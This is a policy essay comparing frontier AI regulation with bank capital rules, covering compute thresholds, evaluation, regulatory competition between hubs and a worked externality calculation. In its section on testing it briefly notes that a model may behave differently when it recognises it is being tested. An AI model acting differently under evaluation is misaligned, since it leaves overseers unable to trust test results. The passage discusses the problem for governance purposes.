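A capital ratio compares the money a bank's owners have put in with the money the bank has at risk. Banks can manipulate both figures, as Lehman and the Icelandic banks did, but supervisors in different countries at least know what they are trying to measure.

Lawmakers have mostly used computing power to decide which AI models need the strictest rules. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). California's law on frontier models starts at 10²⁶. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips for 60 days, about 5.2 million seconds, and each chip does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The total is

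20,000 × (5 × 10¹⁴) × 5.2 million ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations,

or about five times the European threshold and half the Californian one.

A training-compute threshold measures the size of a training run, much as the $250 billion threshold in American banking law measures the size of a bank. It helps regulators decide whom to supervise, but it does not compare danger with protection, which a capital ratio is meant to do. It also goes out of date as methods improve, because a developer can then reach a dangerous ability with less computing power and stay below the threshold.

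*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes AI counterparts to six mechanisms in the Basel III banking agreement, with the heaviest duties for the most important developers and few for small or open-source projects. One is modelled on the capital buffer that bank regulators raise during a credit boom. Regulators decide when to raise it partly by checking whether lending has grown much faster than national income. For AI, an official co-ordinator would consult a public index of surges in progress when adjusting requirements, and would explain its decisions. The paper favours adjustable requirements because firms learn to work around fixed thresholds. It acknowledges that the index could not distinguish real acceleration from companies racing each other, but lending figures don't distinguish a dangerous boom from healthy growth either.

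The parallel is weaker on what the buffer does, because a bank's buffer covers its losses, while no reserve held by a developer could undo a cyberattack. A developer could still hold money or buy insurance to compensate victims. That would also give its owners more to lose, which is the other reason regulators require banks to hold capital.

Testing comes closer to measuring danger directly, but testers have not yet agreed on a method. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports the view of Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Accountants who apply the same rule to the same loans should get roughly the same capital ratio, but teams that test the same model may get quite different results, depending on the instructions, the tools and how long they persist. A model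 may also behave differently if it recognises a test, whereas the quality of a loan does not change when an examiner reviews it.

Some proposals would regulate things that nobody has defined. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) discusses calls to pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process of building better AI. Lorica wonders whether a ban would cover a coding agent that speeds up training, or one that runs experiments and picks the best result. He is sceptical of new AI rules in general, but this objection would trouble supporters of such rules too. He finds it more practical to require developers to evaluate internal models before using them to build successors, but asks who would set the criteria.

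### Who sets the minimum

The Basel Committee took nearly 14 years from its founding at the end of 1974 to reach its first capital agreement. Much of the impetus came from the United States and Britain, whose regulators announced a joint capital standard in January 1987. Other countries had a strong reason to join because their banks wanted to do business in New York and London. The Committee's standards still have no legal force in a country until that country adopts them.

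AI has no equivalent body. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU launched a network of AI safety institutes to work on shared testing methods. The network could not impose a minimum standard, and China was not a member. In the United States, according to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

A company can choose how to interpret a pledge like this. Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic by giving embedded evaluators the same access as employees. The agreements that OpenAI signed in November did not go that far. Mowshowitz still welcomed them because nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything, whereas a bank that meets only half of its capital requirement has broken the rules.

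AI companies also race one another within the same country. Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom, and said that developers must slow how fast they improve their models. He runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, so a general slowdown might help it keep its position. But banks faced similar pressure. A bank that held plenty of extra capital in 2006 earned a lower return than its rivals, and a developer that slows down alone may lose customers to those that don't. A common minimum standard would help even if no government were trying to create a hub.

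### How a failure spreads

A bank can fail because people expect it to, and selling its assets in a hurry can weaken other banks that hold similar ones. A government can usually stop this by lending to the bank or guaranteeing its debts.

*FDR's lesson for AI regulation* (Gruver, 2026) compares today's AI industry to the largely unregulated American finance of the 1930s. One remedy was federal deposit insurance, which Congress created in 1933. It largely ended runs by small savers, because savers who trust the guarantee have no reason to run. Most harm from AI does not come from panic, so no guarantee could prevent it.

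A bank does most of its damage to the public by failing, so a rule that keeps it solvent prevents a great deal of harm. An AI company's model can do harm even when the company is profitable and well managed. A customer may get the model's help with a crime, such as an attack on a hospital. There may be an accident like the summer's break-ins, or thieves may copy the model's weights and remove its safeguards.

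AI is easier to deal with than banking in one respect. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026, whereas a regulator that suspended a bank's business would cause the run it feared. But switching off a model becomes more disruptive as hospitals and power companies come to rely on it, and impossible once copies are in circulation.

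Paech wants authorities to write emergency plans in advance, and contrasts the chaos around Lehman with the more orderly handling of Silicon Valley Bank. The plan for that bank was not enough on its own, and the American government decided over a weekend to protect all its depositors, including those above the insurance limit. A plan for AI could still settle who may order a shutdown and which customers need a substitute first.

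AI could also spread trouble among banks. Paech notes that the OECD and the Financial Stability Board have both identified AI as a possible source of systemic risk. Banks that rely on the same models may all buy or sell at the same time, and many of the companies that supply the models are outside any financial regulator's authority.

### How few developers there are

The FSA regulated 29,000 firms, and the Financial Stability Board lists about 30 globally important banks from ten countries. By contrast, fewer than a dozen companies build the most capable AI models, and nearly all of them are American or Chinese.

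Because there are so few frontier AI developers, a regulator should be able to put a capable team on each one for less than it cost to watch thousands of banks and brokers. The United States and China could together cover most frontier development, whereas the Basel banking accords needed agreement among far more governments. However, these two governments trust each other very little, which would make cooperation difficult.

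A hub has less bargaining power over frontier AI developers than over banks because there are far fewer developers. Before 2008, if one foreign bank disliked London's rules, hundreds of others remained. Governments that court frontier developers are all competing for the same handful of companies. A government that attracts one may hesitate to upset it because there is no obvious replacement.

### When permissive rules pay

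A hub's incentive depends on four quantities. The gain is what the hub earns from being permissive that it would not have earned otherwise. The added risk is the increase in the chance of a serious incident. The harm is what that incident would cost everyone in the world, and the local share of loss is the part that the hub itself bears. Permissive rules pay the hub if

gain > added risk × harm × local share of loss.

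They pay the world only if

gain > added risk × harm.

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that light rules bring a hub £2 billion in wages, taxes and profits over ten years, but raise the chance of a serious incident in that time by 2 percentage points. If the incident would cost £500 billion, the added expected harm is 2% of that, or £10 billion.

| £ billion | Local share 5% | Local share 60% |
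|---|---|---|
| Hub's gain | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Expected harm to the hub | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| Result for the hub | +1.5 | −4.0 |
| Expected harm to the world | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Result for the world | −8.0 | −8.0 |

The world has a net loss of £8 billion in both columns, but the hub has one only in the right-hand column. The hub breaks even when 20% of the £10 billion loss falls on it, because its share then equals its £2 billion gain. Below 20%, a government that looks after its own residents will choose rules that are bad for everyone else.

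In banking, the share of losses borne at home varied widely, with RBS's falling mostly on British taxpayers and Depfa's mostly outside Ireland. A small AI hub would probably bear only a small share of the harm its companies caused. If the harm from a model were spread in proportion to national output, Britain would bear about 3% of it and the United States about a quarter. With the figures above, permissive rules would be a net gain for Britain and a slight net loss for the United States. When a government rescues one of its own banks, it also takes on losses that foreigners would have borne, as the American government did with AIG. No government is under similar pressure to compensate foreigners harmed by one of its AI companies.

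A hub could raise the share of losses that falls on it by making developers liable for harm abroad and requiring them to insure against it. Companies in the hub would then bear the cost and have a reason to reduce the risk.

The result changes when the possible harm is very large. Suppose the incident would cost £100 trillion, somewhat more than a year of the world's output, and light rules raise its chance by only 0.1 percentage points. The expected harm is £100 billion, and Britain's 3% share is £3 billion, which is more than the £2 billion gain. So even a selfish government has reason to be strict if it takes catastrophes seriously.

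RBS is a discouraging precedent. Britain stood to bear a large share of the losses if the bank failed, but this did not make supervisors strict while they thought failure very unlikely. A government's estimate of the added risk may therefore matter more than its share of the loss, and nobody can estimate the risk of frontier AI with much confidence.

### Why regulators undercut one another

A policy that benefits the hub can impose costs on people elsewhere who have no say in it, which economists call an externality. Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2006) model this for banks in *Competition among regulators and credit market integration*. In their model, independent regulators whose banking markets are integrated set standards that are too low for their common good. In an earlier version, *Competition Among Regulators* (Marquez and Dell'Ariccia, 2001), regulators care about their banks' profits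 as well as stability, which fairly describes a regulator with a duty to consider competitiveness.

A single regulator for all the countries would fix the externality, but each country could no longer set rules to suit its own conditions. In the model, countries therefore pool regulation when they are alike, and they gain more from doing so as their markets become more integrated.

Every country will prefer a common standard to setting its own only if the common standard is higher than the strictest one any of them would set alone. Suppose the strict country requires 8% capital and the lax one 5%. Under a common standard of 7%, the lax country has to tighten while the strict one loosens, so both changes hurt the lax country. At 8%, the lax country has to tighten and the strict one changes nothing. The lax country gets something in return only above 8%, because the strict country then becomes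 safer too.

If AI works in the same way, a treaty that extended the EU's current rules to everyone would require permissive hubs to give up an advantage for nothing in return. They would be more willing to sign if Europe also tightened its own rules. The model suggests that a single AI regulator is unlikely, since the United States and China are very different. In the model, when more than two countries are integrated, smaller groups may also be unable to form a union, which can prevent a wider agreement.

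This is theory, and some other models predict the opposite, that a regulator will tighten its own rules to protect itself from a lax neighbour. The evidence from London suggests a moderate effect, since foreign branches replaced only about a third of the lending that British banks cut when their capital requirements rose. Countries can also reach an agreement that doesn't suit all of them. In 1987 the United States and Britain had large enough markets to put pressure on other countries, which is harder when no two governments that want the same rules control the market between them.

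When countries adopt a common written rule, they can shift to competing through lenient supervision, which foreigners can't easily see. An AI agreement that covered only the text of national laws would let countries do the same.

### Where the comparison misleads

Bank supervision is an attractive model for people who want AI rules. Harker (2026) recommends it in the title of *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*. But Citigroup had resident examiners and still had to be rescued. The deeper objection is that 2008 is a story of regulators doing too little, so people who reason from it tend to forget the harm of doing too much.

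The formula can lead to the same mistake because it counts only the hub's gains, and users in other countries also benefit from AI. If light rules also brought foreigners £9 billion of benefits in the first example, the world would gain £11 billion against £10 billion of expected harm, and a strict hub would make foreigners worse off. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. This is a forecast by someone who sells AI, but if he is even partly right, a needless delay could lead to many deaths.

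But some of a hub's gain is business taken from other places, and the world gains nothing when a laboratory moves from Paris to London. Rivals may also release something similar a few months later, so a strict rule may only delay the benefits briefly. Whether the foreign benefits outweigh the foreign risks depends on the rule, and we can't determine it from banking history.

Some rules also add cost without reducing risk. Eurofi's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) reports an industry speaker's complaint, made at a seminar in March, that a single technical fault in a financial product could require two reports in the EU, one under a law on the resilience of financial firms and the other under a law on the security of digital products, although both cover the same danger. The speaker had an interest in fewer reports, but duplication like this does nothing for safety. Rules with high fixed costs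 can also protect large companies from competition. Steele, who wants more AI regulation, warns against locking in a system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors at the public's expense.

Looser rules in a small market may make little difference to companies that must also meet stricter rules elsewhere. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives the example of medicines. American and European regulators cover well over half the world market for new drugs, and smaller countries tend to follow their decisions. Drug companies have to meet the American and European requirements anyway, so a small country that demands less saves them very little and is unlikely to attract much investment. The institute expects the same in AI, and thinks Britain's advantage will lie in things like well-funded regulators that help companies to comply.

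The argument applies to strict countries too. If a small country demands more than the large markets do, a company can leave, which is what British ministers fear. The country can safely ask for roughly what those markets already require, but then its law changes little. The large markets' minimum requirements are also much less settled for AI than for medicines. The EU has postponed part of its AI law, and the United States has no federal approval process for AI models like the one it has for drugs.

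A country's market size matters less when the developer works there, as Google DeepMind does in London. A drug regulator mostly judges a finished product, whereas a British law on AI research could set conditions on the work itself, without relying on the company's need for British customers. The company could respond by moving some training abroad, but many of its researchers might not want to go.
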